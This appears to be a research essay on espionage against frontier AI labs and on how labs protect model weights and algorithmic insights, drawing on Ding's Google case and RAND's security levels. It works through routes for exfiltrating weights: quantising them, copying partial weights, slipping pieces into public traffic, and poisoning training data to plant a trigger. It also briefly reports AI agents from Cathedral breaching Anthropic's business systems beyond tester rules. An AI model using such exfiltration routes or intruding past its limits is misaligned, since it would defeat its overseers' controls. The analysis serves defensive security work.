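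CXMT has not caught up either. Its revenue in 2025 was about $8.6 billion, against $72.3 billion for Samsung's DRAM business. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30% more than the three leaders to make each bit of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM. They attribute CXMT's high profits in 2026 mainly to a worldwide shortage that has raised prices.

CXMT has particular trouble with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that supply AI processors with data. South Korean authorities say the leaked technology helped prepare the way for China to develop HBM. It may have helped with the individual chips, but the process for making ordinary DRAM does not include stacking. Wang and colleagues consider stacking the main obstacle, and they estimate that only about a quarter of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 production is usable.

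Prosecutors' estimate of the damage should also be treated with some caution. They put Samsung's lost sales at 5 trillion won in 2024 alone, about $3.4 billion at 2026 exchange rates. That is slightly more than CXMT's entire revenue that year, which was about $3.3 billion. Prosecutors therefore seem to have assumed that Samsung would otherwise have made every sale that CXMT made, unless they also counted the effect of a new competitor on prices.

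### How far AI resembles chips and cars

Algorithmic insights are the part of AI most like a chip recipe, because both record the results of expensive trial and error and both can be short. Park's 12 pages support the concern that some of an AI lab's best ideas could leak through a phone call, since software that watches for large downloads would miss both a notebook and a call. The cases also suggest that a thief helps a competitor more by working there than by sending files.

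An AI developer should be able to use a stolen idea much faster than CXMT used Samsung's recipe, because it can try a new training method in software, on computers it already has, without building a factory or tuning hundreds of machines. It also has to use the idea quickly. Samsung's process was still worth copying seven years later, but a training method that old would be of little use. At the average pace of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, seven years of progress reduces the computing power needed for the same result more than a thousandfold. In AI, a Korean-style prosecution that ends ten years after the theft would come far too late to limit the damage.

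Model weights are a finished product, while Samsung's recipe was a set of instructions for making one. CXMT's slow progress is therefore not evidence that a stolen model would take years to become useful. The source code that Cao copied is not closely comparable to weights either, because Xpeng would have had to adapt it to a different car with different sensors.

The documents Ding took from Google are closer to Samsung's recipe, because they describe machines and software that someone would still have to build and run. CXMT had German patents, dozens of experienced engineers and a city government willing to lose money for almost a decade, while Zhisuan had nothing comparable. The documents would probably have been worth far more to a large Chinese chip or cloud company than they were to Ding.

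## How much espionage a handful of known cases implies

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner called Ding's theft "probably just the tip of the iceberg". Much of the argument for lab security depends on whether he was right. A single theft by an engineer with a struggling start-up is mainly a problem for Google, but dozens of similar undetected thefts would give governments reason to worry too.

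### Known incidents at AI companies

Apart from the car and chip cases, the public record of thefts and attempts against AI companies comes down to about seven incidents. (This leaves out the Meta and Mistral leaks, after which anyone could copy the models.)

| Incident | What the person took or wanted | Apparent client | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | More than 1,000 infrastructure documents | Himself and his Chinese start-up | None proven at the time of the theft |
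| Intrusion into OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | Details of OpenAI's technology from staff discussions | None known | None known |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, May 2024 | Probably non-public information about generative AI | Unknown | Suspected China-based group; no firm link to the government |
| Xuechen Li at xAI, 2025 | Secrets about the Grok model (alleged) | OpenAI (alleged) | None alleged |
| Google secrets and Iran, 2026 | Google trade secrets (alleged) | Unclear; some material allegedly went to Iran | No Chinese link alleged |
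| Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, 2026 | Recordings of executives' conversations (alleged) | Unclear | Saudi contacts alleged, but no espionage charge |
| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems, 2026 | Business records | None; Cathedral called it research | None |

The hacker in the 2023 incident got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no ties to a foreign government. The article does not allege that China was behind the breach, but people often mention it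 alongside Chinese cases, possibly because Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to its board afterward to warn about Chinese theft.

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes the group behind the phishing as a suspected China-based adversary. In May 2024 an outside source warned OpenAI that the group was sending its employees emails with malicious attachments. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help, and opening the attachment would have given them control of the employee's computer. OpenAI said its existing controls had kept the emails out of work accounts, but did not say what happened to those sent to personal accounts.

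Accounts of the phishing differ on the group's name. OpenAI calls it SweetSpecter. Proofpoint, the security firm that analysed the emails, calls it UNK_SweetSpecter in its *Security Brief*, using a prefix it gives to groups it has not yet observed enough to classify. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) calls it "Diplomatic Specter", but the OpenAI report it links to uses SweetSpecter. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI.

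Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. It thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. Its evidence for a Chinese connection was mostly language traces in the malware, which suggested that the operators spoke Chinese. It could not link the campaign to a state's objectives with high confidence.

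Xuechen Li's case concerns two American companies, xAI and OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li, one of its first engineers, quit three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares and later admitted in writing that he had taken secrets. xAI also sued OpenAI, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes an FBI criminal investigation of Li that also concerns a possible benefit to OpenAI.

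Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors say he plugged a recording device into a USB port behind a television in a meeting room that executives used. Staff found it on 30 September 2026. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, and that OpenAI found no proof he took source code or customer data. Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) notes it was not immediately clear what, if anything, the device had captured.

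Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If Alfozan was working for a government, these allegations suggest it was Saudi Arabia's rather than China's. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 before Judge Chhabria, who also tried Ding.

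US prosecutors have separately brought charges over Google trade secrets, some of which allegedly ended up in Iran. AI agents from Cathedral, a security start-up, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights or source code. Cathedral said it had followed research standards, but Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules for outside testers.

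Two of the seven incidents involve China: Ding's theft and an attempt that reportedly failed.

### From one case to an estimate

Ding's theft is the only one prosecuted from a frontier AI company in which the beneficiary was Chinese. If investigators catch and charge a proportion p of all such thefts, the natural estimate of the total is 1/p, which is two thefts if p is 0.5 and twenty if p is 0.05.

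A single case is also a very small sample, so chance matters. The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of events. If thefts follow this distribution and investigators catch each with probability p, the number of prosecutions follows it too, with an average of p times the average number of thefts.

For an observed count of one, the 95% interval for the average number of prosecutions runs from 0.025 to 5.6. With a true average of 0.025, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing any prosecutions, and with a true average of 5.6, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or fewer. Dividing both ends by p, the probability that a theft is prosecuted, gives the interval for the average number of thefts.

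| Chance p that a theft leads to charges | Best estimate of thefts | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 111 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 557 |

The lower ends are not much use. At a p of 0.5 the lower end is 0.05 thefts, but there was at least one, because Ding committed it. (The interval is for the average rate of theft, which can be below one even when a theft has happened.)

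The estimated number of thefts depends almost entirely on the assumed p. Someone who thinks p is 0.01 will estimate fifty times as many thefts as someone who thinks it is 0.5, even if they agree on every fact about Ding. If prosecutors brought a second case, both estimates would double and still differ by a factor of fifty.

The third premise, that the prosecuted cases are a small part of the total, amounts to saying that p is small, because p is the proportion of thefts that prosecutors have brought to light. The cases can't be the evidence for this, so it has to come from knowledge of how often companies and investigators catch thieves.

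The same method applies to model weights, where no thefts have been prosecuted. The best estimate is zero for any p, but the upper end of the interval is 3.7 divided by p, or about 7 thefts if p is 0.5 and 74 if p is 0.05. If such thefts are hard to catch, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that few have occurred.

The value of p also differs from thief to thief. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators catch half of the careless employees who copy files for their own start-ups, but only one in fifty operations by a trained intelligence service. Ding belongs with the careless employees, so his case suggests there were about two of them. It can't be used to estimate the number of intelligence operations, which could have been zero or more than a hundred.

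Ding's case is weak evidence of state-run espionage. According to Law360, the judge called his efforts disorganised and feeble, and investigators are most likely to catch people like that. If his case implies others that went undetected, those probably involve mostly people like him.

### How likely a theft is to come to light

There seems to be no published measurement of p for AI companies. Breaking p into four steps makes it easier to estimate. The company has to notice the theft and report it, investigators have to identify a suspect, and prosecutors have to file charges openly. If each step happens 70% of the time, p is 0.24 and Ding's case implies about four thefts. If each happens half the time, p is 0.06 and the estimate is 16. People who disagree only slightly about each step can therefore reach very different totals.

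The known cases give some idea of how often companies notice espionage. Google's monitoring flagged only Ding's last upload, and the company found the earlier ones only after an outsider's tip, so The Next Web was generous in crediting Google with detecting the theft. The warning about the phishing also came from outside OpenAI. In South Korea, investigators found Samsung's stolen chip recipe six years later while looking into another leak.

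These examples suggest that companies miss many thefts, but the sample is biased because a theft that a company stops on the first day rarely makes the news. Companies also can't log everything worth stealing, and p must be close to zero for insights passed on in conversation. AI researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could explain certain insights in ten minutes, and that one such insight might make training ten times more efficient.

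Companies that do notice may not report what they find. In the clearest example, OpenAI did not disclose the 2023 intrusion, and outsiders learned of it more than a year later only because two people talked to a newspaper. Publicity can hurt a company's reputation, and a trial can expose more of its secrets. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on employees they suspected of talking to the government.

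The last two steps are harder for some kinds of theft than for others. Ding lived in California under his own name and uploaded files to an account in that name. Hackers in China leave investigators much less evidence, and American police can't arrest them there. Prosecutors do sometimes charge people who are out of reach, as they did with Weibao Wang, the Apple engineer. But intelligence agencies that discover a hacking operation may prefer to watch it in secret, in which case it isn't counted.

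Where investigators look also affects what they find. The FBI's director said in January 2022 that more than 2,000 of its investigations concerned theft by the Chinese government, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025). That focus probably makes p higher for thefts with a Chinese connection than for others. Judge Chhabria similarly doubted that prosecutors would have charged Ding with espionage if the case had involved another country.

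Suppose, again with invented figures, that investigators catch 40% of thefts for Chinese companies and 10% of thefts for American ones. If they prosecute four Chinese cases and one American case, the estimated totals are ten thefts each, even though the prosecutions make it look as if China is behind most of the theft. Companies that lose secrets to an American competitor also tend to sue, as xAI did, so many of those thefts would never appear in a count of prosecutions.

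Greater attention to China therefore makes China's share of known cases larger than its share of all cases, and it leaves fewer undiscovered Chinese thefts for each known one. Advocates who cite both the high proportion of Chinese cases and a large hidden total need to explain how investigators can look so hard at China and still miss nearly all of its thefts.

They reasonably answer that the FBI can investigate only what companies notice. Thefts also take time to detect. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. Frontier labs have been obvious targets only since about the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so some thefts from 2024 or 2025 may still come to light. Any p calculated today is lower than it will be once investigators have had ten years to look.

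It is therefore reasonable to think there have been more thefts than Ding's. For employees who leave with files for a new company, p might well be 0.2 or higher, since they tend to copy a lot at once and then show up at a competitor. For an intelligence service or a leaked conversation, p is probably much lower. Labs could measure the first step by having testers copy files as Ding did and counting how often an alarm goes off.

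### Two decades of reported Chinese espionage

For the economy as a whole, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has collected 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The list excludes spying on American companies in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits by American companies over intellectual property.

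For the cases where it could identify who acted and why, CSIS gives these shares:

| Feature of the case | Share |
|---|---|
| Directly involved Chinese military or government employees | 49% |
| Carried out by private Chinese citizens | 41% |
| Carried out by people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited | 10% |
| Involved hacking, usually by state-affiliated groups | 46% |
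| Sought commercial technology | 54% |
| Sought military technology | 29% |
| Sought information on civilian agencies or politicians | 17% |

Even without Ding's case, this is good evidence that the Chinese state steals commercial technology and often does so by hacking. If Chinese espionage against AI companies resembles the rest of Chinese espionage, nearly half of it would be hacking, and hackers are among the thieves least likely to end up in an American court.

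The 49% figure probably overstates how often thefts with a Chinese connection involve state employees. CSIS was looking mainly for the work of Chinese intelligence officers and their agents, so cases with a state link were more likely to get on its list. Including the 1,200 lawsuits would probably make the share much smaller, although many of those suits may concern ordinary copying rather than espionage.

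CSIS calls its list "more anecdotal than we would like", and some entries support that description. An intrusion into NASA's networks appears twice in the same words, under April 2005 and April 2006. Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer, also appears twice, once for trying to recruit aviation experts and once for his conviction. The list states as fact that Jizhong Chen stole Apple's secrets, although he had not been tried more than three years after his arrest. These errors are small, but they are a reason not to treat the total of 224 as a precise count.

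The trend over time is also hard to interpret. CSIS found that 69% of the incidents became public after Xi Jinping took office, but it accepts that the growth since 2009 could reflect more reporting as well as more spying. Reported incidents fell sharply after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial espionage, but rose again within a year. This suggests the count follows real changes in Chinese espionage, unless American officials publicised fewer cases while the agreement was new.

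CSIS is almost certainly right that its list underestimates the scale of Chinese espionage, but a list of reported cases can't show by how much. It does show how late some discoveries come. Prosecutors charged the Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung in 2008 and concluded that he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. Hackers broke into the Starwood hotel chain in 2014, and the breach came out in 2018. The list leaves out cases that nobody ever discovered, so the real delays are longer on average than it suggests.

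The list also contains little about AI. None of its entries up to the end of 2021 describes the theft of an AI model. One of the closest entries is about APT41, a Chinese hacking group that collected data from machine learning companies among many other targets. Most of those entries predate the boom in language models, so they can't show whether Chinese spies have got into today's labs.

### What insiders believe

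People who work in or near the labs have made much more direct claims. Harris and Harris investigated the security of frontier AI from 2022 to early 2024, and insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They repeated this claim in their April 2025 report and added that all the frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". They interviewed more than 100 specialists for it, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and people who had run hacking operations for states. One lab researcher told them of a running joke that the researcher's own lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

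The insiders either knew of thefts their labs had detected or inferred theft from how easy it would have been. The first would mean that several companies kept quiet for years about losing their most valuable property, which is possible, given OpenAI's silence in 2023. Harris and Harris protect their sources and name no stolen model and no date, so outsiders can't tell which it was. The hundred interviews also aren't independent observations, because the brothers describe a small community in which confidential news travels quickly, and a belief can spread the same way.

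Harris and Harris argue that later public reports show that the insiders' concerns were justified. They cite, among other examples, the phishing of OpenAI's staff, Ding's theft, and the Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' data. These are good reasons to worry about security, but none is a theft of model weights.

Two other accounts are more useful because they refer to specific events. A former senior intelligence official described secret cases in which unpublished Google research had reached China and become widely available to university students there. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property, but does not say who carried it out. If both accounts are accurate, there have been more cases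 than are publicly known. Both are anonymous and second-hand, though, and "intellectual property" could mean anything from a manual to a model.

They also collected evidence that bears on p. A former OpenAI researcher said that two security holes at the company went unfixed for months. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out without detection. OpenAI told Perrigo that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, and that they appeared outdated. If the researcher was right, p for weights at OpenAI was very low for some time, and nobody could rule out a theft, though the holes don't show that one happened.

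Greg Allen, an AI expert at CSIS, argued to Perrigo that thefts should be expected because criminal gangs had already obtained some of Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and China's intelligence services are far more capable. Those services could probably get into an AI company if they tried. Whether they have tried hard depends on their priorities, and even Aschenbrenner believed in 2024 that China had not yet made its greatest effort.

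Marc Andreessen went further than any of them. In a passage that Aschenbrenner quotes, he supposed that China was "getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". But he called this "my own assumption", which he based on how easy it would be to get in, for instance by bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. Alfozan allegedly planted a device of roughly this kind at OpenAI two years later, so Andreessen had a point about the method. But the suspect was an engineer with alleged Saudi contacts, and OpenAI's staff found the device.

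Harris and Harris similarly write that people should assume the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret that American labs know today. They add that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies would have received those secrets. The assumption is sensible for planning security, because a defender who wrongly assumes it is safe may lose everything, which is far worse than wasting some money on a break-in that never happened. But it is a precaution rather than a finding, so it is a mistake for advocates to cite it as evidence of how much China has stolen.

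### The Chinese lag

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, the lower end of the range that Covino and Delaney cited in 2025. One might expect no gap if China were downloading everything from American labs every night. No stolen American model has surfaced in a Chinese product, either.

Edouard Harris of Gladstone told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one lab had told an AI worker the lab wasn't concerned about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. His brother Jeremie was baffled that labs expected thieves to display stolen models on public leaderboards. Gladstone thinks a state that had stolen a model would keep quiet about it.

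Gladstone's reply is convincing if the thief is an intelligence service, which could run a stolen model on its own computers to write malware or sort through intercepted messages without outsiders ever seeing it. The reply is less convincing if the thief is a company, which has to offer a model to customers to make money from it. Many Chinese developers also publish their weights, so an American lab that suspected a copy could compare the published weights with its own.

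Gladstone's reply can show that the lack of a surfaced stolen model is only weak evidence against a theft, but it can't turn that lack into evidence for one. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that China has stolen a frontier model, and thinks a thief would have had a 50% chance of staying hidden until now. Since no stolen model has surfaced, their confidence should fall to 33%. If they accept Gladstone's point and raise the chance of staying hidden to 90%, their confidence should fall only to 47%. Even if they were certain that a thief would stay hidden, their confidence should remain at 50%.

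The seven-month lag does not show how much any theft has helped Chinese labs, because nobody can observe what the lag would have been without theft. It might have been two years if China had stolen nothing, but Chinese labs might equally have reached seven months through their own work. Harris and Harris themselves describe these labs as genuine contenders even without espionage. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that made its training more than ten times as efficient with three fairly simple techniques and then published them. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, could also partly explain how Chinese labs keep up.

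The lag is better evidence about weights than about algorithmic insights. A company that regularly received the newest weights could release something close to the newest model within weeks, so a steady lag of seven months makes it unlikely that Chinese companies are getting weights and using them openly. The lag does not rule out that an intelligence service is getting weights and keeping them to itself.

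A Chinese lab that stole every American algorithmic insight could still be seven months behind if it had too few chips. At the average rate of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, seven months of progress was worth slightly less than a doubling of computing power. If the lab used a stolen insight in its own model, the model would look much the same as if the lab's engineers had thought of it themselves.

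## What the theft of documents shows about the theft of model weights

Ding took no model weights, and prosecutors have never charged anyone with stealing a frontier lab's weights for China. Advocates who use his case to argue for guarding models therefore need the fourth premise, that people who took documents could take weights too. This is close to true at a lab where many engineers can copy the weights like any other file, but much less true at a lab that has built special defences around them.

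### From a laptop and from a server

The table compares Ding's theft with what a thief would face at a lab that meets SL3, the first of RAND's levels to cover insiders.

| | Documents, as Ding took them | Weights, at a lab that meets SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to the defence | Authorised staff can use the model but cannot read the weights directly |
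| Size | About a gigabyte | A terabyte or more |
| How the material leaves | From a laptop to a personal cloud account | From a guarded server, over the network or on a physical drive |
| What could raise an alarm | Labels on confidential files | The amount of outgoing data, unusual requests for access |
| What the thief needs afterwards | Engineers, chips and money to build the system | Enough computing power to run the model |

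Ding could open pages from Google's internal network on his work laptop and paste them into a notes app. From SL2 upwards, RAND asks labs to keep weights only on servers, not on laptops. But a lab at SL2 can still give the whole development team access, and RAND expects that researchers there may make extra copies on other servers. An engineer on that team might be able to copy the weights within the company almost as easily as Ding copied his documents, though getting them out would probably be harder.

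At SL3, even people who work with the model every day cannot read its weights, and RAND offers labs three ways to do this. A lab can let staff use the model only through a few functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns text. A function that returned any single weight on request would fail the check, because a thief could copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times. A lab can also let researchers run any code next to the weights but limit how much data comes out. Or it can give them free use of the weights on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

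Staff occasionally need a full copy of the weights, for instance to set up a new data centre. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy. These rules would be unworkable if most staff needed the raw file, but Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that most work in the labs does not require it.

Stolen weights can also be detected by their size. Google's software checked for labels, which Ding removed by copying and pasting. A limit on outgoing data counts only bytes, so renaming or encrypting the weights would not hide them, because they would still be far larger than a few PDFs.

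Unlike Ding, a thief who did get the weights out would have nothing left to build and would only need to rent computing power. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and even a three-person start-up could rent a few more than that.

### Why labs limit outgoing traffic

If a model's weights consist of one trillion numbers, called parameters, and each is stored in one byte, the weights take up one terabyte. If Ding's 1,255 documents averaged one megabyte each, they took up about 1.26 gigabytes, roughly 1/800 as much.

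The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending one at 100 megabits a second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The last column of the table uses a much lower speed, which RAND gives as an example of a limit for a server where researchers can run their own code.

| Material | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
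|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's documents | 1.26 gigabytes | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | 4 months |
| The whole model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 3 months | 285 years |
| The model at four bits per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit model | 125 gigabytes | Under 3 hours | 12 days | 36 years |

At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy the whole model in a day. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer would take three months, and the security team would have all that time to notice it. Limiting outgoing traffic can therefore give a lab time to stop a theft even if it fails to keep the attacker out.

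The same limits protect documents much less. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, Ding could have sent everything in about four months, and he spread his uploads over almost a year. A lab could therefore protect its weights very well and still lose its documents as Google did.

The last two rows of the table show how a thief could reduce the amount of data to steal. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief will copy only four bits of each parameter, because models still work fairly well at that precision. Many models also consist of parts called experts, only some of which handle any given piece of text, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore tells labs to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

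One of RAND's examples looks too generous by that standard. RAND suggests letting up to 50 approved researchers each take out a gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could remove the four-bit copy in ten months. RAND also suggests capping everyone's combined output at less than 1% of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model, so the monthly allowance suits only a much larger model or a much smaller group.

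Outgoing data is harder to limit on servers that answer the public. If 100 million people each receive 1,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the company sends out 600 gigabytes of text daily, which is more than the four-bit copy of the model. A thief who controlled those servers might try to hide pieces of the weights in this traffic, so a simple cap on volume works best on systems that need to send out little data, such as those used for storage and research.

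Network limits also do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. At SL3, RAND asks for guarded or locked data centres and routine searches for unauthorised devices as well.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about limits on output. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and hardly disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. By the arithmetic, the first group has the stronger case on research servers holding very large models. The second group's case is stronger on public servers than on research servers, and it would be the better one everywhere if small models became dangerous enough to be worth stealing.

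Anthropic and OpenAI both report restricting outgoing traffic. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The company's security systems can block a transfer if they detect unusual traffic. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to weights.

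OpenAI keeps its internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the company keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. OpenAI's rule controls which machines can send data out, while Anthropic limits how much they can send. Neither account gives the permitted rate, so outsiders can't tell which column of the table comes closest.

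### Which of RAND's attackers Ding resembles

RAND's 2024 study, the source of the five security levels, lists 38 ways to steal weights, sorted into nine groups. They range from attacking unpatched software to bribing employees, planting a job candidate and sending soldiers to seize the building. With help from experts, RAND scored each method from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation was to succeed for each of five classes of attacker. The scores are for an average technology company with SL1 security, so a high score doesn't mean that the method would work against a frontier lab.

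Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible for states but not for amateurs, criminals or insiders. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. Their answers varied widely on human spies, physical break-ins and tampering with suppliers, where governments have some of their greatest advantages. But they generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

RAND puts insiders like Ding in its third class, together with crime syndicates, because a lab needs to spend about the same amount to stop either. But Ding already had the access that a syndicate would need to gain, so his case can't show whether a lab would withstand a syndicate, let alone a state.

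In this case, one defence failed and no other defence stopped the theft. RAND recommends two independent layers of security around weights at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a thief who gets past one layer still faces another. Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a sharp reduction unnecessary or impractical.

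More layers of security do not help if they all guard the same route. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack can't make up for weakness against another. A lab with very strict traffic limits could still lose its model through a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

### Why algorithmic insights are closer to what Ding took

The 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same method to algorithmic insights. Most of its 20 experts come from security and only one is listed as an AI researcher, so the study is probably more useful on how secrets leak than on how much secrecy researchers can work under.

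The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight. Of these, 38 come from the work on weights, and the other six matter mainly because people can say, show or remember an insight. A spy can draw a researcher out in conversation, read a screen over someone's shoulder, watch through a window or hide a microphone in a meeting room. Former employees can take what they know to a new job. The sixth, more exotic method is to poison training data so that a model later leaks secrets when given a certain trigger.

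Some of the methods are feasible even for amateurs because they rely on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or misconfigured systems. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal a secret at a conference without realising it is one.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. Ding's 14,000 pages were much bulkier than the best insights, some of which fit into a few lines, but they were similar in most other ways. Many people could open them on ordinary internal pages, and an engineer could read them on a laptop during a normal workday.

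Several of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose at the third level for insights would have made Ding's method harder. They include controls on the clipboard and screenshots, which would act as he copied, before he could remove a label. The list also includes software to detect unusual behaviour by individual users, and formal compartments that each employee needs permission to enter.

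The study's main defence is to divide information into compartments, because a lab can't lock its insights in one room as it can its weights. Compartments also make work harder. When OpenAI divided up its information, some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with, and one person told the Financial Times that "You either had everything or nothing", according to Maginative. The company later refined the system. Limits on access to weights affect most researchers much less, since they seldom need the raw file.

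Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ding's indictment, without naming him, as an example of the risk from former employees. He is a poor example because he uploaded the documents and founded his company while he still worked at Google. A lab that tightened its checks only on people who had resigned would have missed almost everything he did.

### How secure the labs are now

No lab publishes an independent rating on RAND's scale, so the available figures are informed guesses. In early 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by someone who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, put most labs between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart had the impression that most were just finishing SL2. By spring 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged frontier companies to be roughly at SL3. If these guesses are right, the labs rose by at most one level in two years,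 reaching the level meant to stop someone like Ding but not a state.

Anthropic's account fits that estimate. In 2025 it described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's policy at the time. Under that policy, Anthropic set out to protect its weights from ordinary employees, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. It placed "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope, so the policy covered an engineer stealing for his own start-up but not one working for China's Ministry of State Security.

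Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's security must now cover insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and it names RAND's SL4. Recommending this protection does not mean Anthropic has it, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds that the company's published plans show how far it still is from its goals for the following year.

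Traffic limits are one example of what separates the levels. In early 2026 Anthropic enforced its limits through the network, while SL4 requires hardware to enforce them. The difference matters because an attacker who takes over the network's software may be able to lift a limit that the software sets. Anthropic does already use one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run on its computers. (This would not have stopped Ding, whose notes app was an ordinary program.)

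SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted while the model is running, so that even someone who controls the machine can't simply read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Labs want to sell access to their models over the internet, and Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that nobody knew how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker couldn't extract its weights.

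Recent lapses at Anthropic suggest that even SL3 may be too high a rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three from March and April 2026. A misconfigured website system revealed information about a new model, Mythos Preview, before the company meant to announce it. Anthropic then accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, on the day Anthropic launched a restricted release of Mythos Preview, unauthorised users reached the model through a contractor's access.

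None of these lapses is known to have exposed weights. The outsiders obtained information, code and the use of a model, all of which a company has to share more widely than its weights. This would be expected if labs protected their weights better than everything else, but companies also notice public leaks more easily than quiet thefts. A single rating therefore can't show any difference between how well a lab protects its weights and how well it protects everything else.

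The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained one incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took model weights.

Attackers are also improving. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed attack method fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, and AI can now do some work that used to require elite hackers. A small gang with a good model may be able to do what RAND in 2024 expected only of a much larger group, so a lab that keeps the same defences gradually becomes less secure.

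### What Ding's case implies about weights

Ding's case gives good reason to worry about the theft of weights. If a careless engineer with no professional help could go unnoticed at Google, a state could do more. An intelligence service could tell an employee like him which actions the company monitors, recruit a second employee to approve his requests, and have hackers ready to use whatever access the two could provide.

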